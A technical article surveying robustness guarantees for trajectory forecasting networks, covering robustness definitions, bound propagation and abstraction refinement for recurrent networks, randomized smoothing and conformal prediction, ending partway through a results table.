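# Formal verification and randomized smoothing as robustness guarantees for trajectory forecasting networks

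## Trajectory forecasters and what a robustness guarantee says

A trajectory forecaster is a neural network that uses the recent positions of a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle to predict its positions over the next few seconds. Self-driving cars and mobile robots use these forecasts to plan a path around the people near them. Cameras and laser scanners detect the road users, tracking software links each one's detections into a path, and the forecaster extends that path (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024, *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*).

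A robustness guarantee for a trajectory forecasting network is a proved limit on how far its forecast can move, or how wrong it can become, when the input changes by no more than a stated amount. Formal verification proves such a limit by analysing the network's weights. Randomized smoothing builds a new forecaster that averages the network's outputs on many noisy copies of the input, and proves the limit for that forecaster instead. Researchers developed both methods mainly for image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A forecast is a list of coordinates that have no natural bounds, and one input often has several forecasts, so researchers needed new definitions of robustness before they could prove guarantees for forecasters.

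### The forecasting task

Most work on pedestrians uses ETH and UCY, two data sets that record people walking through five scenes. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) follows the usual protocol, in which positions are 0.4 seconds apart and the forecaster observes 8 of them (3.2 seconds) and predicts the next 12 (4.8 seconds). *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) uses 9 observed positions. Each position is a pair of coordinates, so for one pedestrian with 8 observed positions the forecaster turns 16 numbers into 24. Many forecasters also take neighbours' tracks as input, since people walk around each other. With $N$ neighbours, $T_p$ observed steps and $T_f$ future steps, the input has $2T_p(N+1)$ numbers and the output has $2T_f$.

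Many forecasters have two parts. The encoder summarises the observed positions in a vector, and the decoder turns that vector into future positions, often one step at a time, with each output serving as the input for the next step. In that case, an error in the first forecast position feeds into the other eleven, so a bound on the last position has to account for every step before it.

The same eight positions can precede different futures. A pedestrian who walks up to a kerb may cross or wait, so most current forecasters predict several distinct futures, called modes, for one input. Some return a fixed number of paths. DeMo++, a forecaster for road traffic, returns six, each with a confidence score. Other forecasters sample at random from a distribution over paths, so two runs on the same input give different forecasts.

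### Scoring a forecast

Two error measures dominate the field. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the forecast and the true path, averaged over all future steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. For a forecast $\hat{Y}$ and a true path $Y$ over $T$ steps,

$$\mathrm{ADE}(\hat{Y},Y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^{\,t}-y^{t}\rVert_2,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}(\hat{Y},Y)=\lVert \hat{y}^{\,T}-y^{T}\rVert_2 .$$

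Where a forecaster predicts several futures, researchers usually score only the best one. They take $k$ forecasts, compare each with the true path, and report the smallest error:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_k=\min_{i\in\{1,\dots,k\}}\mathrm{ADE}(\hat{Y}_i,Y).$$

On ETH and UCY, $k$ is normally 20. Papers differ slightly in how they take the minimum. *Socialality Anchors* (2026) takes it separately for ADE and FDE, as above, while *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) picks the forecast whose end point is closest to the true one and reports that forecast's ADE.

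Best-of-$k$ scores look much better than scores for a single forecast. On ETH and UCY, the model in *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) makes one forecast per input and has an ADE of 0.29 m and an FDE of 0.51 m. SocialCircle, one of the models compared in *Socialality Anchors*, reaches 0.18 m and 0.29 m with twenty forecasts per input. The effect is clearer within one model. Salehi and colleagues measured an ADE of 1.50 m for the path that DeMo++ ranks first and 0.61 m for the best of its six paths. A car cannot pick the best forecast because it does not know the true path in advance. A certificate on best-of-20 error limits the error of only the closest forecast, so the other nineteen can be wrong by any amount.

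### Where input errors come from

Benchmark recordings are cleaner than what a car perceives on the road, because their makers remove detection and tracking errors. Salehi and colleagues put realistic errors back into Argoverse 2, a large set of driving recordings from six US cities. Their sensing noise has a standard deviation of one thousandth of the distance to the object. They add larger errors where a car learns of a hidden object by radio from another vehicle, because that vehicle's estimate of its own position may be off. Sensing noise alone raised the best-of-6 ADE of DeMo++ from 0.61 m to 0.86 m, and errors with a standard deviation of 2 m in radio-reported positions raised it to 2.46 m.

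A road user can also move so as to mislead the forecaster. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, computed such movements for vehicles about to enter German roundabouts. They changed each vehicle's control inputs so that its path remained drivable. With a perturbation limit of 0.25 m, the average displacement error of the forecaster Trajectron++ rose from 0.116 m to 4.989 m.

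Hagenus and colleagues distinguish adversarial robustness, which concerns small worst-case changes to the input, from natural robustness, which concerns changes consistent with normal driving. A proof over a set of inputs covers both, because it holds for every input in the set regardless of what caused the change. But the set must be large enough to contain the errors that occur.

### The perturbation set

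Write $\hat{X}$ for the observed track as one long vector of coordinates. The perturbation set contains every track within a perturbation radius $r$ of it, and its shape depends on the norm, the measure of size for the change:

$$B_\infty(\hat{X},r)=\{X:\max_j|X_j-\hat{X}_j|\le r\},\qquad B_2(\hat{X},r)=\Big\{X:\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (X_j-\hat{X}_j)^2}\le r\Big\}.$$

The L-infinity norm limits each coordinate separately. With $r=0.1$ m, all eight positions of a pedestrian can shift at once by 10 cm along both axes, or about 14 cm diagonally. The L2 norm limits the shifts jointly across the whole track. With the same $r$, one position can move 10 cm if the other seven stay fixed, or all eight can move 3.5 cm each. The same radius therefore gives very different guarantees in the two norms, and converting between them depends on the number of coordinates. Verification work mostly uses L-infinity,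 while smoothing work mostly uses L2, which suits Gaussian noise because that noise spreads equally in all directions.

A rough calculation shows how much sensing noise such a radius covers. Bahari and colleagues certify pedestrian forecasts for an L2 radius of 0.1 m over 9 positions, or 18 coordinates. With the sensing noise in Salehi and colleagues' work, a pedestrian 20 m away has errors of about 2 cm per coordinate. If these errors are independent, the typical L2 error over the whole track is $0.02\times\sqrt{18}\approx 0.085$ m, just inside the radius. At 50 m the typical error is 0.21 m, which the guarantee does not cover.

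Neither ball is limited by how people walk or cars steer, so both contain jagged tracks that no vehicle could drive, and a guarantee has to cover these too. This is more than necessary against a misleading driver but reasonable against sensor noise, which does produce jagged tracks.

### Label robustness and pure robustness

An image classifier is robust if it assigns the same label to every input in the perturbation set. A forecast's coordinates nearly always move a little when the input is perturbed, so a definition of robustness for forecasters has to state how much movement is too much and what to measure it from. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed two definitions in *TRAJPAC*. Let $g(X)$ be the set of all forecasts the forecaster can give for input $X$, let $Y_f$ be the true future, let $D$ be an error measure such as ADE, and let $s$ be a limit in metres.

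The forecaster has **label robustness** at $\hat{X}$ with radius $r$ if every forecast stays within $s$ of the true future:

$$\forall X\in B(\hat{X},r),\ \forall Y\in g(X):\quad D(Y,Y_f)\le s .$$

It has **pure robustness** if every forecast stays within $s$ of some forecast for the unperturbed input:

$$\forall X\in B(\hat{X},r),\ \forall Y\in g(X),\ \exists\,\hat{Y}\in g(\hat{X}):\quad D(Y,\hat{Y})\le s .$$

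Where there are neighbours, each of their tracks may change within its own ball as well.

Label robustness requires both accuracy and stability. A forecaster that is already 1.2 m off on the clean input fails for $s=1$ m at every radius, however stable it is. Pure robustness requires only stability, so a network that outputs the same path for every input is purely robust at any radius, even with $s=0$, though it is useless for forecasting. Because ADE obeys the triangle inequality, label robustness with limit $s$ implies pure robustness with limit $2s$. Conversely, pure robustness with limit $s$ implies label robustness with limit $s+e$ if every clean forecast lies within $e$ of the truth.

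A car cannot check label robustness while driving, because the check needs $Y_f$, the pedestrian's path over the next 4.8 seconds, which the car observes only after it has had to decide. Recorded data sets include the true future path, so a label robustness certificate is a proof about one recorded case, and a high pass rate over many recordings is statistical evidence about robustness on the street. Pure robustness needs only the forecaster and the current input, so a car could in principle check it while driving. The ball is then centred on the observed track, which may already contain an error, and the clean track lies inside the ball as long as that error is no larger than $r$.

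Both definitions become more complicated when a forecaster predicts several possible paths, or modes. Suppose it predicts that a pedestrian may cross or may wait, and the two paths lie more than $2s$ apart. No true future can be within $s$ of both, so label robustness fails even though both predictions were reasonable. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps this strict version, which it calls "robustness for all possible predictions", and adds a weaker one that requires only the forecast closest to the true future to stay within $s$ of it. The weaker version also requires knowing the true future to determine which forecast is closest.

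Pure robustness has a different gap. If a perturbation removes the crossing forecast and leaves only the waiting one, the condition still holds because every remaining forecast is close to a clean forecast, but the warning is lost. This cannot happen when the ball is centred on the observed track and contains the clean track. The definition then ensures that every forecast the clean track would have given has a close match in the actual output, so no warning can disappear, although spurious ones can appear.

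### Formal verification and randomized smoothing

In formal verification, a program (the verifier) receives a network, a perturbation set and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) write this task in *SoundnessBench* as proving $h(x)>0$ for all $x$ in the set, where $h$ is a function of the network's output. For the label robustness of a forecaster with one output, $h(x)$ could be $s-\mathrm{ADE}(f(x),Y_f)$. The set is infinite, so the verifier cannot test every input. Many verifiers instead use bound propagation, which passes ranges or linear inequalities through the network layer by layer. This produces sound bounds, an output range that provably contains every output the network can give on the set. If the whole range satisfies the property, the proof is complete. If the range is too wide to decide, the verifier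 can split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one. The tool α,β-CROWN works this way and won the 2026 edition of the field's annual contest (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The guarantee applies to the base forecaster, which is the trained network without modification.

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the weights. It replaces the base forecaster $f$ with a smoothed forecaster

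$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+\varepsilon)],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where the noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added Gaussian noise. In practice a program runs $f$ on a finite number of noisy copies, 100 in the experiments of Bahari and colleagues, and takes the mean or the median of the outputs. Two inputs that lie close together, relative to $\sigma$, have noisy copies that largely overlap, so their averages cannot differ much, and a theorem turns the ratio of perturbation radius to noise level into a bound on the output. The guarantee concerns the smoothed forecaster only. The base forecaster may still jump by metres on the same inputs, and a car that wants the guarantee has to use the smoothed one and pay for the extra runs.

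A proof method is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if an answer of "not verified" also means that a counterexample exists. An incomplete method may fail to verify a robust network because its bounds are loose. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK* that complete verification is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows very rapidly with network size. Methods that handle larger networks usually do so by accepting looser bounds.

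The remaining two terms, deterministic and probabilistic, describe whether a method can certify a false property by chance. A deterministic method, such as bound propagation, never does. A probabilistic method may do so with a small probability $\alpha$ because it relies on random sampling. Smoothing as practised on forecasters is probabilistic, since it estimates averages from samples, and the TrajRS experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.001. The confidence level $1-\alpha$ refers to the draw of the noise samples. Unless that draw was unrepresentative, the certificate covers every point in the perturbation set. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee is weaker because, with stated confidence, it covers all but a small fraction of the inputs in the set, and a misleading track may lie in that fraction.

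A verifier based on a sound method can still give wrong answers if its software has errors. Zhou and colleagues found that three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, reported proofs of false properties. In two of the three, the cause was a mistaken assumption about one layer type in a shared library, which its developers have since corrected. The competition deters such errors by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while networks run in finite-precision arithmetic. As Ladner and colleagues explain, a violation very close to the limit can therefore appear or vanish with the software version. The organisers do not penalise counterexamples whose outputs miss the required violation by up to 0.0001. For a forecast in metres, that would be a tenth of a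 millimetre, which is too small to matter in traffic.

### Attack testing and conformal prediction

Many papers on robust forecasting report tests against attacks instead of proofs. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the input in small steps that increase the error, and moves it back into the perturbation set whenever it leaves. If PGD finds a bad forecast, the forecaster is not robust at that radius, but if it finds none, the forecaster may still not be robust. A successful attack therefore gives an upper limit on the true robust radius, while a certificate gives a lower limit.

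Zhou and colleagues showed that surviving a strong attack does not prove a network robust. They trained 26 small classifiers with deliberately planted counterexamples, then searched for these with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. The searches missed 206 planted counterexamples. In the two networks they examined more closely, these inputs lay within a thousandth of a unit of the region where the network answers correctly, so the pockets of wrong answers were tiny. Because they trained the networks to hide the counterexamples, the result does not show how often such pockets arise by accident.

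Conformal prediction provides a different proven guarantee, a bound on the forecast error that holds with a chosen probability. It takes a trained forecaster and $K$ recorded calibration cases that were not used in training, computes the forecast error for each case, and sets a threshold $\bar{\alpha}$ slightly above the desired quantile of these errors. With 1,000 cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 901st smallest error. For a new input, the true path lies within $\bar{\alpha}$ of the forecast with probability at least 90%. The proof assumes only that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, which holds if all of them are independent draws from the same source.

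This guarantee covers the true path, and a car can use it without knowing the future, which is not possible with label robustness. But it holds only on average over cases like the calibration data, and it does not cover what happens when someone alters a particular input. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calibrated image classifiers for 90% coverage on clean images. Coverage fell to 87% under mild Gaussian noise and 50% under the strongest noise. Even without any shift, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. In the same work, only 55% of the sets drawn reached it. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which uses conformal regions around a learned trajectory predictor for safe planning, adds a margin for the same reason. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini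 and colleagues, 2024) notes that deliberate changes to inputs also break the assumption that new cases are like the calibration data. *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Neural Network Models* (He, 2024) built an attack specifically against trajectory predictors with conformal regions.

The two kinds of guarantee can be combined. Jeary and colleagues use neural network verification to restore coverage under attack, and *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) notes that either a verifier or randomized smoothing can supply the necessary bounds. For a forecaster with a single output, suppose the true path lies within $\bar{\alpha}$ of the clean forecast with probability 90%, and a pure robustness certificate at the observed track guarantees that the forecast moves by at most $s$ within radius $r$. If the input error is no larger than $r$, the true path lies within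 $\bar{\alpha}+s$ of the forecast the car actually has, with probability at least 90%. The calibration must use the same forecaster that the certificate covers, which for smoothing means the smoothed one, and a probabilistic certificate adds a small chance of error.

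## Sound bounds for recurrent networks, from POPQORN to abstraction refinement

At each step of a sequence, a recurrent network combines the new input with its hidden state, a vector that summarises the earlier steps, to produce the next hidden state. Many trajectory forecasters use recurrent networks as encoder and decoder. To verify such a network, researchers unroll it, writing out its steps as a deep network whose layers share the same weights. With 8 observed and 12 forecast positions, there are 20 steps. Bound propagation can then go through the steps in order, but any overestimate at one step carries into every later step. The main methods differ in how well they limit the growth of these overestimates.

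### Interval arithmetic on a small forecaster

Interval arithmetic is the simplest kind of bound propagation. It stores a lower and an upper limit, written $[a,b]$, for every number in the network. Adding $[a,b]$ and $[c,d]$ gives $[a+c,\,b+d]$, and subtracting $[c,d]$ from $[a,b]$ gives $[a-d,\,b-c]$. For an activation function that never decreases, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)=\max(v,0)$, it applies the function to both limits.

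Consider a forecaster for a pedestrian on a straight line, whose previous position is $x_{-1}$ and whose current position is $x_0$. It repeats the last movement if that movement was forward, and otherwise predicts that the pedestrian stands still:

$$y_0=x_0,\qquad y_1=x_0+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_{-1}),\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+\mathrm{ReLU}(y_k-y_{k-1}).$$

With $x_{-1}=0$ and $x_0=0.5$ m, the forecast is 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m. If each input can move by up to 0.1 m, $x_{-1}$ lies in $[-0.1,0.1]$ and $x_0$ in $[0.4,0.6]$. Their difference lies in $[0.3,0.7]$, and adding $x_0$ gives $[0.7,1.3]$ for $y_1$. For the second step, $y_1-y_0$ lies between $0.7-0.6=0.1$ and $1.3-0.4=0.9$, so $y_2$ lies in $[0.8,2.2]$. For the third, $y_2-y_1$ lies between $0.8-1.3=-0.5$ and $2.2-0.7=1.5$. ReLU raises the lower limit to 0, so $y_3$ lies in $[0.8,3.7]$.

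These limits are sound, but the last two ranges are too wide. In every allowed input, the pedestrian moves forward by at least 0.3 m, so ReLU never changes its input and the forecast is $y_k=(k+1)x_0-k\,x_{-1}$. The exact ranges follow from this formula.

| Step | Interval arithmetic (m) | Exact range (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 3.7 | 1.3 to 2.7 |

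The subtraction $y_1-y_0$ introduces the error. Its upper limit of 0.9 combines $y_1=1.3$ with $y_0=0.4$, but the first requires $x_0=0.6$ and the second requires $x_0=0.4$. Interval arithmetic stores the range of each number but not how it depends on the inputs, so it treats two numbers that share an input as if they could vary independently.

A decoder that takes its own outputs as inputs repeats this error at every step. From the third step on, each step roughly doubles the width of the interval in the example but widens the exact range by only 0.4 m. After twelve steps, the exact range is 4.0 to 9.0 m, while interval arithmetic gives 0.8 to 1,485.6 m.

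In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) analysed when intervals grow in this way. Take a recurrence $h_t=T_t h_{t-1}+u_t$, where $u_t$ is the contribution of the input at step $t$. A change in an early input affects later steps through the product of the matrices $T$. Interval arithmetic in effect uses the product of their absolute values. If no matrix has a negative entry, the two products are equal and the intervals lose no precision from step to step. If some entries are negative, effects that cancel in the network add up in the bounds. This is likely to affect forecasting networks, because computing velocity as the difference between two positions introduces a minus sign.

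In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, the state consists of two numbers, and each step rotates it and shrinks it by about 15%. When each input stays within $\pm\varepsilon$, the length of the true state never exceeds about $4.7\,\varepsilon$. The interval around each number, however, has a half-width of $2.5\,\varepsilon\,(1.2^t-1)$, which reaches $93\,\varepsilon$ after 20 steps. They also constructed a small LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, whose true states stay close together under small input changes. Its intervals still grow to a width of at least 0.94 however small the changes are, although smaller changes take longer to do so. In the gated networks they trained on text, the intervals became uninformative after a few dozen words or word pieces. A 20-step forecaster runs for fewer steps than that, but the first example shows that intervals can become far too wide within 20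 steps.

### Linear bounds and back-substitution

Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence on the inputs. Instead of two numbers, it computes two linear functions of the input, one that never lies above the output and one that never lies below it. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, introduced this approach for recurrent networks, and described their method as the first to give such networks robustness bounds with a guarantee. For a plain recurrent network with $m$ steps, write

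$$v^{(t)}=W a^{(t-1)}+U x^{(t)}+b,\qquad a^{(t)}=\phi\big(v^{(t)}\big),\qquad F=V a^{(m)}+d,$$

where $x^{(t)}$ is the input at step $t$, $a^{(t)}$ the hidden state, $\phi$ the activation function and $F$ the output. The numbers in $v^{(t)}$, to which the network applies the activation function, are called pre-activations. Everything except $\phi$ is already linear, so only $\phi$ needs an approximation.

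Suppose the verifier knows that a pre-activation $v$ lies between $l$ and $u$. It then chooses two straight lines that enclose the activation function on that range:

$$\lambda_L v+\mu_L\;\le\;\phi(v)\;\le\;\lambda_U v+\mu_U\qquad\text{for } l\le v\le u .$$

For ReLU, both lines are $v$ if $l\ge 0$ and zero if $u\le 0$, so the bounds are exact in these two cases. If the range crosses zero, the best upper line is $\frac{u}{u-l}(v-l)$, which joins the two ends of the curve. The lower line must pass through the origin but can have any slope from 0 to 1. For tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, the lines leave a gap unless the range is a single point.

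The verifier then works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound on one output coordinate, it looks at the weight of each number in the last hidden state. Where the weight is positive, it replaces the activation with its upper line, and where the weight is negative, with its lower line. The result is a linear function of $v^{(m)}$, and therefore of $a^{(m-1)}$ and $x^{(m)}$. The verifier repeats the substitution for $a^{(m-1)}$ and continues until only inputs remain:

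$$F\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{m}A^{(t)}x^{(t)}+c .$$

If each input $x^{(t)}$ can move by at most $r$ from its observed value $\hat{x}^{(t)}$ in the $L_p$ norm, the largest value of the right-hand side has a closed formula:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m}\Big(A^{(t)}\hat{x}^{(t)}+r\,\lVert A^{(t)}\rVert_q\Big)+c,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1 .$$

A lower bound follows in the same way, with the roles of the lines exchanged. The formula uses a separate ball of radius $r$ for each step. In the L2 norm, these balls together contain the single ball of radius $r$ for the whole track, so a certificate for the separate balls also covers the joint one.

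The verifier computes the limits $l$ and $u$ forward in time. At each step, it runs a back-substitution for the pre-activations, using the lines it has already found for earlier steps. Twenty steps therefore require passes of length 1 through 20, or 210 step-lengths in total, compared with 20 for interval arithmetic.

In the pedestrian example, back-substitution gives $y_1-y_0=x_0-x_{-1}$, which lies in $[0.3,0.7]$. Because this interval is positive, ReLU is exact at the second step, and by the same argument at the third. The final function, $y_3=4x_0-3x_{-1}$, equals 2.0 m on the observed input. If each input can move by up to 0.1 m, the bound is $2.0\pm 0.1\,(4+3)$, or 1.3 to 2.7 m, which is the exact range. With a joint L2 radius of 0.1 m, the bound is $2.0\pm 0.1\sqrt{4^2+3^2}$, or 1.5 to 2.5 m.

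Looser intermediate limits widen the final bound. If a verifier used the interval $[-0.5,1.5]$ for the third pre-activation, it would treat the ReLU's input as crossing zero, and the bound would widen to about 1.2 to 2.9 m. This is still tighter than the interval result of 0.8 to 3.7 m, because the lines are still written in terms of the shared inputs.

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses zonotopes, which preserve the same information while working forward. A zonotope writes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms, each between −1 and 1. In the example, $x_0=0.5+0.1e_1$ and $x_{-1}=0.1e_2$. The forecaster's rule gives $y_1=1.0+0.2e_1-0.1e_2$, and subtracting $x_0$ at the next step cancels part of the $e_1$ term. The third step is $y_3=2.0+0.4e_1-0.3e_2$, again with the exact range. Each activation that is not exact adds a new error term for the gap between the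 two lines that bound it, which must be parallel in a zonotope.

### Products of gates in LSTMs

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) controls its memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much information to keep. It has a cell state $c^{(t)}$ as well as a hidden state $a^{(t)}$. Four sets of pre-activations, $v_f$, $v_i$, $v_g$ and $v_o$, are linear in the current input and the previous hidden state. With $\mathrm{sig}(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$, the sigmoid function, the update is

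$$c^{(t)}=\mathrm{sig}(v_f)\,c^{(t-1)}+\mathrm{sig}(v_i)\tanh(v_g),\qquad a^{(t)}=\mathrm{sig}(v_o)\tanh\big(c^{(t)}\big).$$

All products here are coordinate by coordinate. Each step contains three of them, and the graph of a product of two variables is a surface, so a line is not enough. Ko and colleagues enclose each surface between two planes. For the product that writes new information to the cell, for example, they look for coefficients such that

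$$\lambda_L v_i+\kappa_L v_g+\mu_L\;\le\;\mathrm{sig}(v_i)\tanh(v_g)\;\le\;\lambda_U v_i+\kappa_U v_g+\mu_U$$

over the whole rectangle of possible values. Back-substitution then continues as before, choosing the upper or lower plane according to the sign of the weight. They find the planes by gradient descent, a numerical search that has to run for every product in the network, and this makes the method slow on LSTMs.

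Du and colleagues replaced the search with formulas. Their simpler version bounds the two factors first and then their product. If $x$ lies in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y,u_y]$, the planes have slope $(l_y+u_y)/2$ in $x$ and $(l_x+u_x)/2$ in $y$, and the gap between them is half the area of the rectangle. For a gate value $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and a tanh value $y$ between 0.2 and 0.6, this gives

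$$0.4x+0.5y-0.22\;\le\;xy\;\le\;0.4x+0.5y-0.18 .$$

The gap is 0.04 everywhere on the rectangle. Interval arithmetic would give $[0.08,0.36]$, a range seven times as wide that no longer depends on $x$ or $y$. But the simpler version introduces three errors, one each for the sigmoid, the tanh and the product. The full version therefore bounds $\mathrm{sig}(v)\tanh(w)$ directly, using formulas for nine cases that depend on the signs of the limits. On an LSTM with one step and 32 hidden units, the direct planes raised the average certified radius from 0.0132 to 0.0187 and the average running time from 0.90 to 2.66 minutes.

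Later work has tried to place the planes better. Prover, another verifier from 2021, samples points on the surface and uses linear programming to minimise the total distance from the plane to the points. A plane that clears every sampled point may still cut the surface elsewhere, so the verifier has to check for this and shift the plane if necessary. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead minimises the volume between the two planes, plus a penalty for steep planes. It also divides the rectangle into smaller regions and combines planes from each. The resulting tool, DeepPrism, certified more inputs than earlier tools in image, speech and sentiment classification.

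They attribute part of this improvement to computing both planes together. In their formulation, however, each plane has its own constraints and the objective is a sum of one term for each plane, so solving for them together gives the same planes as solving for them separately. The improvement must come from the other changes: an objective that does not depend on which points the program samples, the penalty on steep planes, and the smaller regions.

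### POPQORN and Cert-RNN in tests

Ko and colleagues tested POPQORN on three classification tasks. In the first, plain recurrent networks and LSTMs with 32 to 128 hidden units classified MNIST images of handwritten digits, each fed in as 4, 7 or 14 slices. For each image, the program searched for the largest radius at which the lower bound on the correct digit's score exceeded the upper bound on every other digit's score.

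The certified radii were much smaller than the changes with which attacks succeeded. For the LSTM with 4 slices and 32 hidden units, the average certified L-infinity radius was 0.020, while attacks succeeded with an average change of 0.255. For the plain network with 14 slices and 64 units, the figures were 0.009 and 0.327. Because the two values differed by a factor of 13 to 38, the true robust radius remains largely unknown. The gap was wider for longer sequences, which is expected if slack in the bounds accumulates over time. Certifying 1,000 images on a server with 16 graphics processors took about four hours for the LSTMs with 4 slices and a day for those with 14.

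The second task used drawn digits, recorded as sequences of pen movements, and in the third, LSTMs sorted written questions by topic. In both, Ko and colleagues certified one pen movement or word at a time, holding the others fixed, to find which ones affected the label most.

Du and colleagues compared Cert-RNN with POPQORN on digits, film reviews, toxic comments and malicious web addresses. Their digit networks had up to 14 steps and 128 hidden units. The largest gain they highlight is for RNN-2-32, a plain network with 2 steps and 32 hidden units, where Cert-RNN's certified radius averaged 1.86 times POPQORN's. Results for four of the digit networks show that the benefit differed for LSTMs.

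| Network (steps, hidden units) | POPQORN: mean radius | POPQORN: minutes | Cert-RNN: mean radius | Cert-RNN: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 2, 32 | 0.0084 | 0.13 | 0.0157 | 0.61 |
| Plain, 14, 64 | 0.0089 | 2.31 | 0.0166 | 14.38 |
| LSTM, 1, 32 | 0.0152 | 46.78 | 0.0187 | 2.66 |
| LSTM, 7, 32 | 0.0054 | 1,522.77 | 0.0056 | 90.99 |

For plain networks, Cert-RNN certified nearly twice the radius POPQORN did but took longer, partly because its program did not run in parallel. For the seven-step LSTM, it certified almost the same radius as POPQORN in an hour and a half instead of 25 hours. The gain on plain networks more likely comes from Cert-RNN's tighter linear bounds on tanh than from the shared error terms in zonotopes, which Du and colleagues credit for their larger radii. They say that POPQORN loses this shared information because it uses interval arithmetic, but POPQORN's linear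 functions also refer back to shared inputs.

These radii are also larger than a forecaster could expect, because this comparison allowed only one input step to change at a time, whereas sensor noise affects every observed position. When Du and colleagues let all steps change at once, the average radius for the plain network with 14 steps and 64 units fell from 0.0166 to 0.0074.

### Abstraction refinement

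When the bounds are too wide to decide a problem, abstraction refinement splits it into cases, as α,β-CROWN does. Lin and Hong developed a version for recurrent networks in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (June 2026). It divides the possible values of individual hidden units at individual steps.

The procedure starts with linear bounds in the style of POPQORN and stops if they prove that the label cannot change. Otherwise, it lists every hidden unit at every time step whose pre-activation range $[l,u]$ crosses zero, because the enclosing lines leave the widest gaps there. It then chooses one unit, splits its range into $[l,0]$ and $[0,u]$, and recomputes the bounds for all later time steps in each case. If the bounds prove the property in both cases, the proof is complete, because every input belongs to at least one of them. If not, it splits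 another unit in each case, and reports "unknown" if the property is still unproven at a fixed depth.

For ReLU, the bounds at the split unit are exact in each case. In an illustration by Lin and Hong, the unit's input range is $[-0.04,0.09]$. The two enclosing lines are 0.028 apart before the split, and the gap is zero in both cases afterwards. Before the split, the lower bound on the correct label's score is 0.18 and the highest upper bound on a rival's is 0.21, so the proof fails. After one split, these bounds are 0.23 and 0.19 in the positive case and 0.27 and 0.17 in the negative case, so the proof succeeds in both. Removing a gap at an early step has the greatest effect because the gap would otherwise enter every later step.

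Tanh remains curved in both cases, but shorter ranges allow closer lines. Zero is not always the best place to split the range, so for LSTMs, Lin and Hong choose the point that minimises the total area between the lines in the two cases. This area is never larger than without a split, because the options include the endpoints of the range, which correspond to no split.

A smaller area at one unit does not guarantee a tighter final bound. In the pedestrian example, suppose each input can move by 0.3 m instead of 0.1 m. The pedestrian may now have stepped back, since $x_0-x_{-1}$ lies in $[-0.1,1.1]$, and the third forecast ranges from exactly 0.2 to 4.1 m. Linear bounds with the parallel lines that Lin and Hong use give −0.05 to 4.1 m. Splitting at zero makes the forecast $4x_0-3x_{-1}$ in the positive case and $x_0$ in the negative case. If the verifier considers only the inputs that belong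 to each case, both minimums are 0.2 m and the bound is exact. But Lin and Hong's closed formula takes each minimum over the whole perturbation set, including inputs that belong to the other case. Over that set, $4x_0-3x_{-1}$ falls to −0.1 m, so the lower bound is still sound but looser than the −0.05 m obtained without splitting.

Splitting at one more place can double the number of cases, which limits how far the method can go. A network with 45 steps and 128 hidden units has 5,760 places to split. Lin and Hong therefore rank the candidates with SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to its output. They keep the top five and split them in order of time. Splitting every case at each of the five places creates at most 32 cases and takes at most 31 splits, the most they allow.

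#### Test networks and results

The main tests used plain recurrent classifiers with 16 to 128 hidden units and ReLU or tanh activations. Some classified small photographs from CIFAR10, after Lin and Hong reshaped each photograph into a sequence of 8 to 32 steps. The others classified handwritten digits from 30 to 45 pen movements. A third test used LSTMs with 4 to 32 hidden units on digit images in 1 to 7 steps. Each test used the first 50 samples of its data set, and the property to verify was that the network keeps its original label, even if that label is wrong.

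For each sample, they increased the L2 radius per step from 0.005 in increments of 0.001, up to a maximum of 0.1, until the unrefined bounds failed. They then applied refinement at that radius and counted the sample as recovered if the proof succeeded. The table gives recovered samples as a share of those that needed refinement.

| Data and steps | ReLU, 16 units | ReLU, 64 units | Tanh, 16 units | Tanh, 64 units |
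|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 8 steps | 24 of 43 | 32 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
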